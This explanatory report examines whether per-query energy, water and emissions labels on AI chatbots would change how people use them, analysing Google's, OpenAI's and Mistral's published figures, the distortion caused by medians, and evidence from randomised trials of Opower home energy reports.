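# Would energy and water figures for each query change how people use AI?

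## How a footprint label could change AI use

A footprint label shows people the energy, water or emissions behind a product they are using or about to choose. It can be a number, a grade or a comparison. Refrigerators and cars have carried such labels for decades. Most AI chatbots have none, although the data-centre computers that produce their answers need electricity to run and often water to stay cool. Some researchers, campaigners and regulators want AI companies to disclose how much is used for each question. They hope, partly, that people who see the figures will use AI less or choose versions that need less energy and water.

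Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a packing list for a weekend's hiking, and a label below the answer shows "0.34 Wh, 0.3 mL of water". This is a per-query figure, an estimate of the electricity, water or emissions attributed to one query, meaning a message and its answer. Companies often count in "prompts" instead, though strictly a prompt is only the message. The numbers in this example are the ChatGPT averages that Sam Altman, chief executive of its maker OpenAI, gave in a June 2025 essay, which the blogger Willison quotes.

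A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, so 0.34 Wh runs a ten-watt LED bulb for about two minutes. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on electricity bills, is a thousand watt-hours, or about 2,900 queries at Altman's average. The 0.3 millilitres of water is about six drops. Water consumption counts only water that evaporates or otherwise does not return to its source, not water that a cooling system withdraws and puts back. Labels can also give emissions in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (gCO₂e), which express each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

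A model is the software that writes a chatbot's answers, and many chatbots offer several. Training a model takes a great deal of energy once, and each answer then takes a little more, during a stage called inference. Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and energy use rises with the number of tokens. A per-query figure suits a single exchange like the packing list, but it is less suited to an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps. One request to an agent can set off dozens of model calls.

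### Four forms of disclosure

The grey line is the most literal form, a note under each answer. One demonstration from 2025, Hugging Face's *ChatUI-energy*, estimates energy in real time as the conversation runs and converts it into everyday equivalents such as charging a phone. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts openly available AI models.)

A grade can inform users when they pick a model, before they send a query. Hugging Face, the software company Salesforce, the AI developer Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University built the AI Energy Score, which rates models from one to five stars on their relative energy efficiency in ten common tasks, such as generating text or transcribing audio. When the Financial Times' *We still don’t know how much energy AI consumes* described the scheme in 2025, no large technology company had agreed to use it to test its own models.

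A periodic usage report would add up a person's queries over a week or a month, much like an electricity bill. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Users Energy Usage Dashboard*, asked for such a summary in ChatGPT, along with a tracker for each query. At Altman's average energy per query, thirty queries a day would use about 0.3 kWh a month, roughly enough to boil two full kettles. How large that total seems could depend on what the designer compares it to.

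Finally, a company can publish figures in a report or blog post without changing the product. Google has reported that a median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot uses 0.24 Wh. The French developer Mistral AI reported in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* that a 400-token answer (about 300 English words) from its assistant Le Chat emits 1.14 gCO₂e and uses 45 mL of water. That is about 140 times Altman's water figure, and readers cannot tell from the figures alone how much of the gap comes from the systems and how much from how the water was counted. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) similarly notes that neither Google nor Mistral gave its cumulative usage or described its representative prompts, so their figures cannot be compared.

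### Who asks for disclosure, and why

The best-known advocate of a footprint label is Sasha Luccioni, who worked on AI's environmental costs at Hugging Face for four years before co-founding the Sustainable AI Group. In WIRED's *What It Will Take to Make AI Sustainable* (May 2026), she wished for "a little meter or info box" in ChatGPT or Claude that would show the energy used by each query or conversation when it ends, and ideally the emissions and power source. She granted that a single query may not matter much, but said, "Even if the numbers are tiny, we still should get them," since people already have such numbers for transport and nutrition. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues had argued in *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) that companies became less open about these costs as models grew, which left users with little or no information.

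The case for footprint labels combines two arguments that need different evidence. The first is about the right to know. Ana Pinheiro Privette, a former sustainability official at Amazon Web Services, said in ABC News' *AI is an energy and water hog* (2026) that without transparency, users are not really choosing. That argument holds even if nobody changes their habits. The second is a prediction about behaviour. Hugging Face's climate lead suggested in the Financial Times piece that knowing the energy behind each request "might" make people more careful about superfluous tasks, such as looking up a nation's capital, but did not estimate how much more careful.

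Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, found no environmental information for 84% of AI models. In *Generative AI* (2026), it called on public authorities to require more disclosure and suggested a mandatory European label that could include the energy consumed per prompt, an idea the European Commission is already studying. In a March 2025 Project Syndicate essay, Boris Ruf proposed a label modelled on those for car efficiency, with electricity per token as one possible metric. Mistral wants companies to be required to disclose the impacts of both training and individual requests, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment*. Mistral would lose little from such a rule because it has already published its own assessment.

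A reasonable objection to labels is that they focus on users rather than AI companies. Knowable Magazine reports that AI text and images are probably "a mere sliver" of any one person's environmental footprint, and the experts it interviewed hold the companies mainly responsible.

### What chatbots show now

A few small services already display per-query figures. ChatNetZero, a chatbot that answers questions about climate pledges, added one on 22 April 2026. It shows watt-hours and equivalents such as running a household appliance, according to Net Zero Tracker's *ChatNetZero Sets Benchmark for AI Energy Transparency and Climate Data Accuracy* (2026). The figure is estimated from published benchmarks and response times rather than metered. The display also compares ChatNetZero's energy use with ChatGPT's for the same question, according to Trellis' *This AI tool for net-zero research discloses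 its energy use*. The developers calculate that if everyone in Ireland asked ChatNetZero one question instead of asking a general-purpose system, they would save about 1,410 kWh in total. For a population of some 5.4 million, that is 0.26 Wh per person.

BeeChat's *New exciting features* (2025) announced that a Swiss university's chatbot would show an approximate energy figure and a price for every prompt, with totals for the conversation. The French government's compar:IA reaches far more people. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the service had drawn more than 300,000 visitors by February 2026, and they expected over 1.5 million students to use it that year through a national digital-skills programme. Visitors put a question to two unnamed models, vote for the better answer, and only then see the models' names and an estimate of each answer's environmental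 impact. The estimates are based on the number of tokens and the model's size and design. For proprietary models, the team has to estimate the size and design too.

The largest services have been slower to show users their footprint. Luccioni's wish implies that neither ChatGPT nor Claude had a meter in May 2026. Earth911's *Your AI Carbon Footprint* lists only OpenAI and Google, among the big providers it covers, as having disclosed a specific per-query energy figure, and both did so outside the chat window. In late September the Sustainable AI Group launched CLEER, a method for outsiders to estimate the resource use of closed models, whose workings their companies keep private.

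The services that label their footprint are mostly ones that have a small footprint to advertise or want to educate the public. Their users probably differ from the average ChatGPT user, so findings about how they respond to labels may not apply more widely.

### Ways a label can work

A label can correct a false belief about AI's footprint, but whether people then use AI more or less depends on what they believed before. Someone who thought AI had no footprint may cut back, while someone who had heard that each question uses a bottle of water may ask more. The second case could be common, because Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, writes that a single chatbot query uses less energy than many fear. Accurate figures might therefore raise use. Arcep cites a 2025 study by Moravec and colleagues in which the most frequent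 users of generative AI were generally less aware of the environmental issues. These users might learn the most from a label, or they might be the people who care least, and the correlation doesn't show which.

A label can also make a known footprint more salient, meaning that it draws more attention at the moment of choice. Timing matters a lot because a note under an answer appears after the data centre has used the energy, so it can only affect the next query, whereas a grade in the model menu appears before the user chooses.

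Guilt and social norms work differently because they attach a feeling to the number. Luccioni appealed to something like this when she told the Associated Press, in the article that ABC News carried, that using ChatGPT for multiplication goes "against the trend" of recycling and eating vegan. A usage report could do the same by comparing a person's use with that of similar people. Even a tiny figure may influence the decision of someone who feels guilty or judged.

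The remaining route is a supplier response, in which companies change their products because they must publish information about them. A firm facing a bad grade might route easy questions to a smaller model or shorten its default answers, which would reduce everyone's footprint, including that of people who never looked at the label. According to the Financial Times piece, transparency would push businesses that build on AI towards smaller models, and Luccioni told WIRED that a bet on sustainability could give one of the big providers a competitive advantage. If neither users nor suppliers react, disclosure is a symbolic policy, meaning one that signals concern but has little effect on the outcome it names, though it might still satisfy the right to know.

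### Behaviours a label could change

The energy that a service uses to answer people is a product of three quantities:

energy = number of users × queries per user × energy per query

People can reduce the last of these by asking for shorter answers or choosing a lighter model, but some changes save much more than others. In a 2025 study that Knowable Magazine describes, Ivana Drobnjak, a computer scientist at University College London, tested several options on Meta's Llama 3.1. Telling the model to halve its output cut energy use by 50%, while halving the length of the question cut it by 5%. The experts in the ABC News article advise people to write concisely and skip the pleasantries, but by Drobnjak's figures, shortening the answer saves far more. A per-query figure alone would not show people this, because it does not separate the question's share from the answer's.

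The choice of model matters even more. In the same study, small specialised models used 15 to 50 times less energy than Llama for translating, summarising and answering questions, and got better results. Settings within one model can matter too. A version of Alibaba's Qwen wrote about ten times as many words in its reasoning mode, where it works through a problem at length, as in ordinary conversation. Someone who sends a tenth fewer queries saves about a tenth of the energy, but moving half of their queries to a model that needs a fifteenth as much energy would save about 47%, provided they don't have to ask again after getting the smaller model's answers.

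Leaving the service is the hardest behaviour to interpret, because the labelled company's records would show the same drop in use wherever people went. Someone who goes back to a cookbook saves all the energy and water their recipe queries would have used, while someone who switches to an unlabelled rival with a larger model saves none and may use more.

### How researchers measure the effect

Comparing AI use before and after a label appears would be misleading, because use is growing for other reasons. In France, the share of people using generative AI rose from 20% in 2023 to 48% in 2025, according to Arcep. Use could still rise steeply even if a label held it down. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees the label, so the two groups should otherwise differ only in small, accidental ways that statistics can allow for.

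The average treatment effect is the mean difference in behaviour between people randomly given the information and people not given it. If the group without a label sends an average of 50 queries a week and the labelled group sends 49, the effect is a reduction of one query a week, or 2%. (These numbers, and those in the next two paragraphs, are invented.) The popularity of compar:IA cannot provide such an estimate. Its display appears after the vote, so it cannot have influenced that vote. People who skip the vote don't see the display, but they chose to skip it, so those who see the display and those who don't are not random groups.

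If the share of users who pick the smaller model goes from 10% to 15%, it has risen by 5 percentage points, or 50 percent. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds larger, so percentages need to be read with care.

Volunteers for a study of green computing probably care more about energy use than most people, so an effect found among them may shrink when a company shows the label to everyone. Suppose 5% of users switch on an optional energy display and cut their use by 40%. If their use was average before, total use falls by only 2%. Surveys may also overstate the effect, because people give up nothing by saying they would pick the greener model, but may give up quality or time by using it for a report due that evening. Observed choices in a working product are therefore stronger evidence.

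Even a well-run experiment on users leaves out the supplier response, because both groups use the same product while it runs. Many experiments are also short, which makes it hard to measure persistence, meaning how much of an effect remains as the information is repeated or after it stops. A user who notices the label on the first day may have stopped reading it by the hundredth query. To measure persistence, researchers have to leave the label in place for months, then remove it for some users and see whether their old habits return.

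## Google's per-prompt figure and what it leaves out

Google has published the best-documented number that a footprint label could show. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median text prompt in the company's Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh of electricity, consumed 0.26 mL of water and caused 0.03 gCO₂e of emissions in May 2025. Google could measure its own machines, while outsiders had previously had to guess at the models and hardware behind a chatbot, and their estimates ranged from about 0.3 Wh to almost 7 Wh per query. *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy* (Crownhart, 2025) called the result the most transparent estimate yet from a big AI company.

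### From server power to 0.24 Wh

Google's engineers listed every model that serves the Gemini apps, including the supporting models that classify and route prompts. They matched those models to the computers running them, recorded how much power each computer drew, and added up the energy over a day or longer. Then they divided by the number of prompts that users sent in that time. The result has four parts:

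- 0.14 Wh for the AI chips while they work
- 0.06 Wh for the processors and memory of the host computers that run the chips
- 0.02 Wh for idle machines that Google keeps ready for surges and breakdowns
- 0.02 Wh for building overhead, such as cooling and power conversion

Google calculates the overhead from a standard ratio called power usage effectiveness, the electricity a whole data centre uses divided by the electricity its computers use. Google's average is 1.09, so every watt-hour of computing needs another 0.09 Wh for the building. For a prompt that needs 0.22 Wh of computing, the overhead is 0.02 Wh.

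When Google's team counted only the working chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of its data centres, the per-prompt figure fell to 0.10 Wh. Laboratory benchmarks measure energy in roughly this way. The choice of what to count changed the figure 2.4-fold for the same product in the same month. Benchmarks have the same problem. Two of them give results that differ sixfold for the energy per prompt of one openly available model, Llama 3.1 70B.

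Even the broader count includes only equipment that Google controls. It omits the internet outside Google's network, the user's phone or laptop, data storage and the training of the models. It covers only text prompts, not requests for images or video. Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google's paper never precisely defines a prompt, which makes it unclear how a long agent task would count. Vahdat and Dean (2025) added in the accompanying Google blog post, *How much energy does Google’s AI use?*, that no independent third party had verified the data.

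### How Google gets water and carbon from energy

Google did not meter the water behind each prompt. It multiplied energy by the average amount of fresh water that its data centres consume per unit of computing energy, 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is the same as 1.15 mL per watt-hour. The factor applies to the computing energy before building overhead:

(0.24 − 0.02) Wh × 1.15 mL per Wh ≈ 0.25 mL

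The published figure is 0.26 mL, and rounding in the energy components can explain the difference. (Applying the factor to the full 0.24 Wh would give 0.28 mL.) Google describes 0.26 mL as five drops, at 0.05 mL a drop.

Because 1.15 is an annual average over many sites, 0.26 mL does not describe any particular prompt. An air-cooled data centre consumes hardly any water, while one that evaporates water on a hot afternoon may consume much more than the average. Google says all its new data centres in areas of high water stress will use air cooling in normal operation. A user there could then see a label showing five drops for a query that used almost no water locally.

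Google calculates carbon emissions similarly. It multiplies 0.24 Wh by 94 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour to get 0.023 g, then adds 0.010 g, mostly for manufacturing the hardware. The total of 0.033 g rounds to the published 0.03 g. But the 94-gram factor is market-based, so it credits Google for the clean energy it buys. The location-based factor, which reflects the power grids where the data centres stand, was 345 grams. Using that factor raises the electricity emissions to 0.083 g and the total to about 0.093 g, about three times the published figure.

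### Power stations, clean-energy purchases and training

The sharpest criticism concerned water. "They're just hiding the critical information," Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's water use at the University of California, Riverside, told The Verge, in a remark that PC Gamer repeated. Many power stations also evaporate water for cooling, which Google's figure leaves out. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* that researchers put the real figure far higher when they include power stations. How much higher depends on where the electricity comes from. Each litre that power stations consume per kilowatt-hour adds 0.24 mL to a prompt, so at a hypothetical two litres the total would be 0.74 mL, or about fifteen drops.

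In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, the blogger Masley replied that The Verge's headline would reinforce a common belief that chatbots add a lot to a person's water use, when the amounts are tiny. Ren is right that the label would be wrong by a large factor, but the corrected amount would still be small, as Masley says. A thousand prompts at 0.74 mL each would use about three-quarters of a litre.

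Google's choice of carbon factor follows the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard that most companies use, and the paper publishes both factors, so readers can recalculate the result. But buying renewable certificates does not necessarily reduce a grid's emissions when a data centre draws power from it. Users who want to know a query's emissions would therefore prefer the location-based figure, though those comparing companies might want to reward the purchases.

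Leaving out training is easier to defend if the label is meant to guide behaviour, because asking one fewer question does not reduce the energy already used for training. Including it would also require dividing the training energy by the total number of queries the model will ever answer, which nobody knows while the model is still in use. The omission matters more if the label is meant to serve users' right to know, since they may reasonably want to see the product's full environmental impact.

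The Decoder called Google's television comparison "classic PR" because it draws attention to one low-impact query and away from the billions that people send each day. (A 100-watt television uses 0.24 Wh in just under nine seconds.) A billion prompts would use 240,000 kWh if the mean were 0.24 Wh, but Google's figure is not a mean.

### How OpenAI's and Mistral's figures compare

| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral |
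|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | none given |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 0.32 mL | 45 mL |
| Emissions | 0.03 gCO₂e | none given | 1.14 gCO₂e |
| Unit | median text prompt | "average" query | 400-token answer |
| Date | May 2025 | June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Method | measured energy, on-site water | unpublished | life cycle assessment |

OpenAI's 0.34 Wh looks comparable to Google's figure, but as Elsworth and colleagues note, Altman didn't say how it was calculated or what it covered. "Average" might mean the mean or the typical value, and the number might or might not include idle machines. Dividing OpenAI's water figure of 0.32 mL by 0.34 Wh gives 0.94 litres per kilowatt-hour, a little below Google's factor, which suggests that OpenAI also counted only the water used at its data centres.

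Altman's later statements about water are hard to reconcile. Abdullahi (2026), in *Sam Altman Calls AI Water Usage Claims ‘Totally Insane’*, reports that he said in February 2026 that OpenAI's data centres no longer used evaporative cooling. In September he said that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one California almond, though Kanchwala, in *Sam Altman Defends ChatGPT's Water Use*, reports that he admitted the figure might not be exact. At 0.32 mL each, 38,000 queries use about 12 litres. If an almond takes that much, the comparison restates the 2025 figure and does not reflect the change in cooling. Media Bias Fact Check's *Does one California almond use as much water as 38,000 ChatGPT queries?* carries a "mostly false" rating and puts the equivalent at 1,000 to 10,000 prompts. Ren told Becker (2026), in *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?*,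 that no single statistic can cover all queries, because water use depends on the site, the weather, the cooling system, the length of the prompt and answer, and the amount of reasoning.

Mistral's figure of 45 mL is about 170 times Google's. It comes from a life cycle assessment, which normally covers the factories and power stations behind a product, so it would include water that Google excludes. If the only difference were that Le Chat used more electricity than Gemini, with the same accounting and the same supply, its water and carbon figures would exceed Google's by the same factor. But Mistral's carbon figure is only about 35 times Google's, or 12 times with the location-based factor. Some of the difference in water must therefore come from what Mistral counted or from where its electricity and hardware came from.

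### What providers have disclosed since

These figures are all from 2025, before most of today's models and before agents became common. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's number predates GPT-5. Peters (2025) cites an outside estimate for GPT-5, made without internal data, of up to 40 Wh per prompt, more than a hundred times Altman's average. At the end of September 2026, Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported that no AI company had published a comparison of its models' energy use. Users therefore have no official figure to consult when they choose between a quick model and one that reasons at length, or when they hand a job to an agent.

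Outside estimates partly fill the gap. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* matches each closed model to open ones with similar observed performance and infers its energy use from theirs, for both chat and agent sessions. Heatmap News reports that, by this method, larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI used nearly four times as much energy on average as the companies' smaller ones. The dashboard assumes the same number of tokens for every model, so the gap would be wider if the larger model also writes more. It does not cover water yet. Its carbon estimates assume by default that gas generators at the data centre supply the power, at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour. That is almost seven times the factor Google uses for its own emissions, so two carefully made labels could show the same energy use but electricity emissions that differ almost sevenfold.

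There is also some direct evidence on reasoning, though it comes from small models run on a consumer graphics card. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) measured 3,590 joules per prompt, or about 1 Wh, for a model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and reasoning switched on. A half-billion-parameter model without reasoning used 98.6 joules, about a thirty-sixth as much. Size accounts for some of that difference, but the reasoning model also generated nearly four times as many tokens. Even a small model can therefore use more energy than Google's median prompt if its reasoning runs long enough.

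### Why a median misleads

Suppose someone sends ten queries in a day, with these invented energy figures: seven quick questions use 0.2 Wh each, two queries about long documents use 0.5 Wh each, and one hard problem given to a reasoning model uses 5 Wh. The median is 0.2 Wh, which describes a typical query well, but multiplying it by ten gives 2 Wh, and the actual total is 7.4 Wh. The mean is 0.74 Wh, and the hard problem accounts for 68% of the energy. If that problem used 10 Wh instead of 5, the total would rise by two-thirds and the median would stay the same.

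A label that showed 0.2 Wh for every prompt would also fail to show users which choice saves the most energy. In the example, dropping a quick question saves 0.2 Wh, while moving the hard problem to a lighter model could save as much as dropping twenty quick questions.

Real prompt lengths are skewed, with some long prompts pulling the mean well above the median. *Denoising Surface* (2026) compares two collections of prompts. Both have a median length of 42 tokens, but their means are 99.8 and 207.7. Two services could therefore report the same median even if one processed about twice as much text per prompt on average.

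Google had a defensible reason to report a median rather than a mean. A few prompts with very long text, or on models that few people use, consume a disproportionate share of the energy, and that share changes a lot over time, so a mean would fluctuate and wouldn't represent a typical prompt. But the published figure is the average for one model, not the median of individual prompts. To choose that model, the team calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and went up the list until it had covered half of all prompts.

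If a light model answered 60% of prompts at an average of 0.24 Wh each and a heavy one answered the other 40% at 3 Wh, Google's method would give a median of 0.24 Wh, although the mean would be 1.34 Wh. If the heavy model's share increased to 51%, the median would rise to 3 Wh. Google has not published its mean, so outsiders cannot tell how far it is from the median.

### Garland and Heneghan's estimate of the shortfall

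Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, tried to work out how much electricity an organisation misses when it multiplies a typical figure by its number of prompts. They are at Griffith University in Australia, and their paper appeared in November. Their model, SULLEE, first estimates the energy of a single request:

energy = power × (tokens read × time per token read + tokens written × time per token written) × overhead

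The overhead covers the building, uneven demand, networking and spare machines. The researchers represented closed models with four equally weighted stand-ins, built from the published specifications of large open models. They drew thousands of random requests from six types of task. Mean energy use ranged from 0.26 Wh for general chat to 5.5 Wh for deep problem solving, with reasoning at 1.6 Wh.

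Across all tasks, the median request used 0.297 Wh and the mean was 0.797 Wh. The 10% of requests that used the most energy accounted for 57.8% of the total, and the top 1% accounted for 22.6%. In November 2026, a Washington Post opinion piece had used a median to compare a hundred questions to heating a burrito. On Garland and Heneghan's figures, a hundred requests would use about 80 Wh based on the mean, rather than the 30 Wh that the median implies.

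The second stage of the model scales this up to a university with 20,000 students and adds the calls that agents and other software make without a user typing anything. In the present-day scenario, people send about 17.2 million messages a year, which lead to 19.4 million model calls and use 17.3 megawatt-hours (1 MWh is 1,000 kWh). Multiplying the messages by the median gives 5.1 MWh, which is too low by a factor of 3.4. In the heavy-use scenario for 2030, 64.6 million messages lead to 140 million calls and use 287 MWh. The same multiplication gives 19.2 MWh, which is too low by a factor of 15.

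Each factor is the product of two errors, counting messages instead of calls and using the median call instead of the average one. In the present-day scenario, there are 1.13 calls per message, and the average call uses about three times as much electricity as the median. In the 2030 scenario, there are 2.17 calls per message, and the average call uses nearly seven times the median because agents pass long documents and search results back and forth. Replacing the median with the mean would not fix this. Even multiplied by all the calls, the mean accounts for 89% of the electricity in the present-day scenario and only 39% in the 2030 one, where agents use about 78% of the electricity and ordinary general chat about 2%.

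The model behind these factors predicted the speed of real hardware to within a factor of two in 12 of 13 tests that the researchers had held back. Its median is also close to Google's 0.24 Wh, OpenAI's 0.34 Wh and a 0.31 Wh estimate from Microsoft Research, none of which the researchers used to tune it. The agreement with Microsoft is weaker evidence, because SULLEE uses several assumptions from the same Microsoft paper. The mix of tasks is much less certain. The researchers assumed that general chat makes up only 20% to 40% of a university's requests, and that reasoning and deep problem solving together make up at least 14%. For general chat alone, the mean is less than twice the median, so the error would be much smaller for people who mostly ask for recipes and packing lists. The annual total is also uncertain, with the model's estimates for present-day use ranging from 3.1 to 47.1 MWh.

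The 2030 scenario also assumes today's efficiency. An eightfold improvement would cut its total to about 36 MWh. If the improvement were uniform, the factor of 15 would not change, because the median would fall by the same proportion.

The footprint can be small even when the relative error is large. If Google's 0.24 Wh were too low by the same factor of 3.4, the corrected figure would be about 0.8 Wh, which is what a television uses in half a minute. For most of the universities that Garland and Heneghan examined, current AI use came to roughly 0.1% of the universities' reported indirect emissions.

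### How quickly a printed number goes out of date

According to Elsworth and colleagues, the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines, which multiply to about 32, consistent with the total after rounding. Working backwards from the May 2025 figure gives about 7.9 Wh for the median prompt in May 2024. A label printed that month would have been 33 times too high a year later. If the fall was steady, energy per prompt dropped by a quarter every month, and a label would have shown twice the true value after about ten weeks.

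Google's definition of the median makes the fall harder to interpret. If Google moved most users from a large model to a small one during the year, the median would drop sharply even if neither model had become more efficient. Those prompts would use less energy, but the drop would be a poor guide to the energy used by a difficult request that still needs the large model.

We can't assume that the trend has continued. Vahdat and Dean warned that the figure would change with new models and new habits. Longer reasoning and agents raise it, while efficiency gains lower it. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* described a chip OpenAI had designed that answers queries with less power. Eighteen months after Google took its measurements, the news still cited the five drops of water, and no outsider could say whether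 the current energy figure was a tenth of 0.24 Wh or several times as much.

People who build labels from published estimates have the same problem. GPTFootprint, a browser extension for ChatGPT users, showed 2.9 Wh per query, more than eight times Altman's average.

### What an accurate label would state

Garland and Heneghan's list of what a provider should disclose with any per-query figure includes the unit, the number of tokens read and written, whether the figure is a mean or a median, the model and type of hardware, how busy the machines are, which equipment and overheads the figure covers, and the place and period any carbon factor applies to. For water, a label should also separate what the data centre consumes from what power stations consume.

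The essentials could go in one line, with the rest behind a link. That line might read as follows, with invented numbers: "This answer used about 0.9 Wh (one model call, 600 tokens written), estimated from this model's average in September 2026. Water: 1 mL for cooling, 2 mL at power stations. Training not included." For an agent, the display would need to show the total for the completed task.

Even this line would have to include the word "estimated", because companies process many users' requests together on the same chips. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) found that energy per token fell about 45-fold, from 3.9 to 0.088 joules, as more requests shared each step. At those extremes, a 400-token answer would use 0.43 Wh or 0.01 Wh. A label that changed with the number of simultaneous requests would be accurate but useless for choosing a model, so an average over a week or a month would serve users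 better.

Skipping one query also probably saves less energy right away than the label would suggest. Google's 0.24 Wh includes a share of the energy used by machines that stay on whether or not anyone sends that prompt, and a chip already working on many requests needs little extra energy for one more. The saving would come closer to that figure only if enough people cut back for long enough that Google ran fewer machines.

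## Home energy reports

Since 2008, many American utilities have mailed home energy reports, letters that show how much electricity a household uses and how that compares with its neighbours' use. The letters resemble the usage summary that a user requested for ChatGPT on OpenAI's forum. Researchers have studied the letters in more than a hundred randomised trials, some long enough to show how households respond when the letters become routine and when they stop.

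### What the letter shows and who receives it

A company called Opower produces the letters, and utilities pay for them mainly to meet state requirements to save energy. The first page compares the household's recent electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size, which researchers call a social comparison. Light users see "Great" and moderate users see "Good", with smiley faces. The letter also gives tips chosen for the household. For example, a home that used a lot of electricity last summer is more likely to get a tip about efficient air conditioners.

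Allcott (2009), in *Social Norms and Energy Conservation*, evaluated an early trial at Connexus Energy, a Minnesota utility. Of 78,492 households with a year of billing history, 39,217 were randomly chosen to receive letters and the rest formed a control group. Households did not have to volunteer, and the trial measured their electricity use with meter readings rather than surveys. Those that received monthly letters used 1.9% to 2.0% less electricity than they otherwise would have.

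### An average saving of 2%

The Minnesota result held up in a much larger sample. *Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) analysed trials with 600,000 households across the United States and found an average reduction of 2.0%. *Opower*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials, puts this at 0.62 kWh a day. Use fell at all twelve utilities, by between 1.4% and 3.3%, and monthly letters saved half a percentage point more than quarterly ones.

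A utility would have to raise electricity prices by 11% to 20% to get the same short-run effect as the letters. The equivalent price rise is that large mostly because households respond so little to prices at first. If a 20% rise reduces use by only 2%, the letters need only a 2% reduction to match it.

Savings also varied widely with past electricity use. The tenth of households that had used the most cut their use by 6.3%, while the tenth that had used the least cut theirs by 0.3%. Heavy users have more waste to remove, and they also receive the least favorable comparison. The averages can't separate these two explanations for the gap, because a household's past use determines both how much it can save and what its letter shows.

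In absolute terms, the savings are large compared with the energy most people use on chatbots. At Altman's average for ChatGPT, 0.62 kWh would power about 1,800 queries, so few people could save that much in a day even by giving up the chatbot.

### Action and backsliding

An average over a year or more doesn't show changes from week to week. *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014) examines Opower's three longest-running programmes, which covered 234,000 households in the upper Midwest, the Northwest and the Southwest. Opower supplied the data and could review the paper before publication, but only for factual accuracy. About 2% of recipients opted out over four to five years.

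The utility in the Northwest had meters that recorded electricity use every day. The first letters arrived around 24 October 2008, and by 3 November the recipients were using 0.3 to 0.4 kWh a day less, or 1% to 1.3% of their average use. That is like turning off six old 60-watt bulbs for an hour. After each of the first few letters, use fell within days, the saving peaked about ten days after the letter arrived, and people then drifted back towards their old behaviour. Allcott and Rogers call this pattern "action and backsliding".

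Households that received quarterly letters had the most time to backslide between them. Each of the first four letters cut their electricity use by about 0.2 kWh a day between the week before it arrived and the second week after. If those cuts had lasted, they would have totaled 0.79 kWh a day, but just before the fifth letter, the households were saving only 0.35 kWh a day. Monthly recipients kept more of their savings, 0.52 kWh a day out of a possible 0.74, because the next letter came before they had backslid far. At the quarterly group's rate of backsliding, the effect of a single early letter would have disappeared in a little over three months.

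From the fifth letter on, the immediate drop in electricity use was less than a fifth as large. The same utility's average saving still rose from 0.44 kWh a day in the first year to 0.64 kWh in the second. People no longer reacted sharply when a letter arrived, but they had kept more of the changes they made earlier.

### What happens when the letters stop

After about two years, Opower stopped sending letters to about a third of the recipients at each site, chosen at random, and kept sending them to the rest. This allowed a direct measurement of how well the savings lasted after the letters stopped. The table gives the savings in kilowatt-hours per household per day, compared with homes that never received a letter. Average use at all three sites was about 30 kWh a day.

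| Site | Second year of letters | Later years, letters stopped | Later years, letters continued | Saving lost each year after letters stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Midwest | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Northwest | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Southwest | 0.84 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.09 |

Households whose letters had stopped still used about 2% less electricity than the control group, on average, over the following two to three years. Their savings shrank by 10% to 20% a year, whereas between the first few letters savings had shrunk four to eight times as fast. If the decline continued in a straight line, the savings would last five to ten years in total, though the data end well before that.

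Households that kept getting the letters saved 50% to 60% more than those whose letters had stopped, so they were still responding to them. In the Northwest and Southwest, their savings were still growing in the later years. In the upper Midwest, Opower reduced the letters to two a year, and the savings began to shrink slightly.

Close to 60% of the discontinued group's electricity savings during the study came after the last letter, although regulators had typically assumed that savings ended when the letters did. Over the whole period, each of these households saved between 1,004 and 1,487 kWh, and its letters cost $17 to $20 to print and mail.

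This result depended on sending letters repeatedly. Allcott and Rogers project that a single letter would save about 23 kWh before its effect wore off, while two years of letters would save at least 43 times as much for no more than 19 times the cost. The projection assumes that the effect declines in a straight line, but it suggests that a recurring report would change behaviour more than a one-off announcement like Google's blog post.

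### Habits or new equipment

The first letters seem to have worked mainly by reminding people to do things like turn off the lights, and the motivation wore off after a week or two. New information is unlikely to be the full explanation, because recipients would then have adjusted once and stayed at the new level instead of backsliding. In surveys, they mostly reported putting more effort into things they already did, rather than trying new ones.

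The lasting savings need another explanation, but equipment bought with utility rebates or loans accounts for little of them. New equipment could produce lasting savings because an efficient refrigerator saves electricity whether or not its owner remembers the letter. Allcott and Rogers checked the utilities' records of rebates and loans for appliances, insulation, heating and cooling. In the Southwest, 48 of every 1,000 recipients used these programmes in the first two years, compared with 44 of every 1,000 households in the control group. The extra purchases would save about 14 Wh a day, less than 2% of the total effect of 860 Wh. In the Northwest, rebated purchases in the third year accounted for even less.

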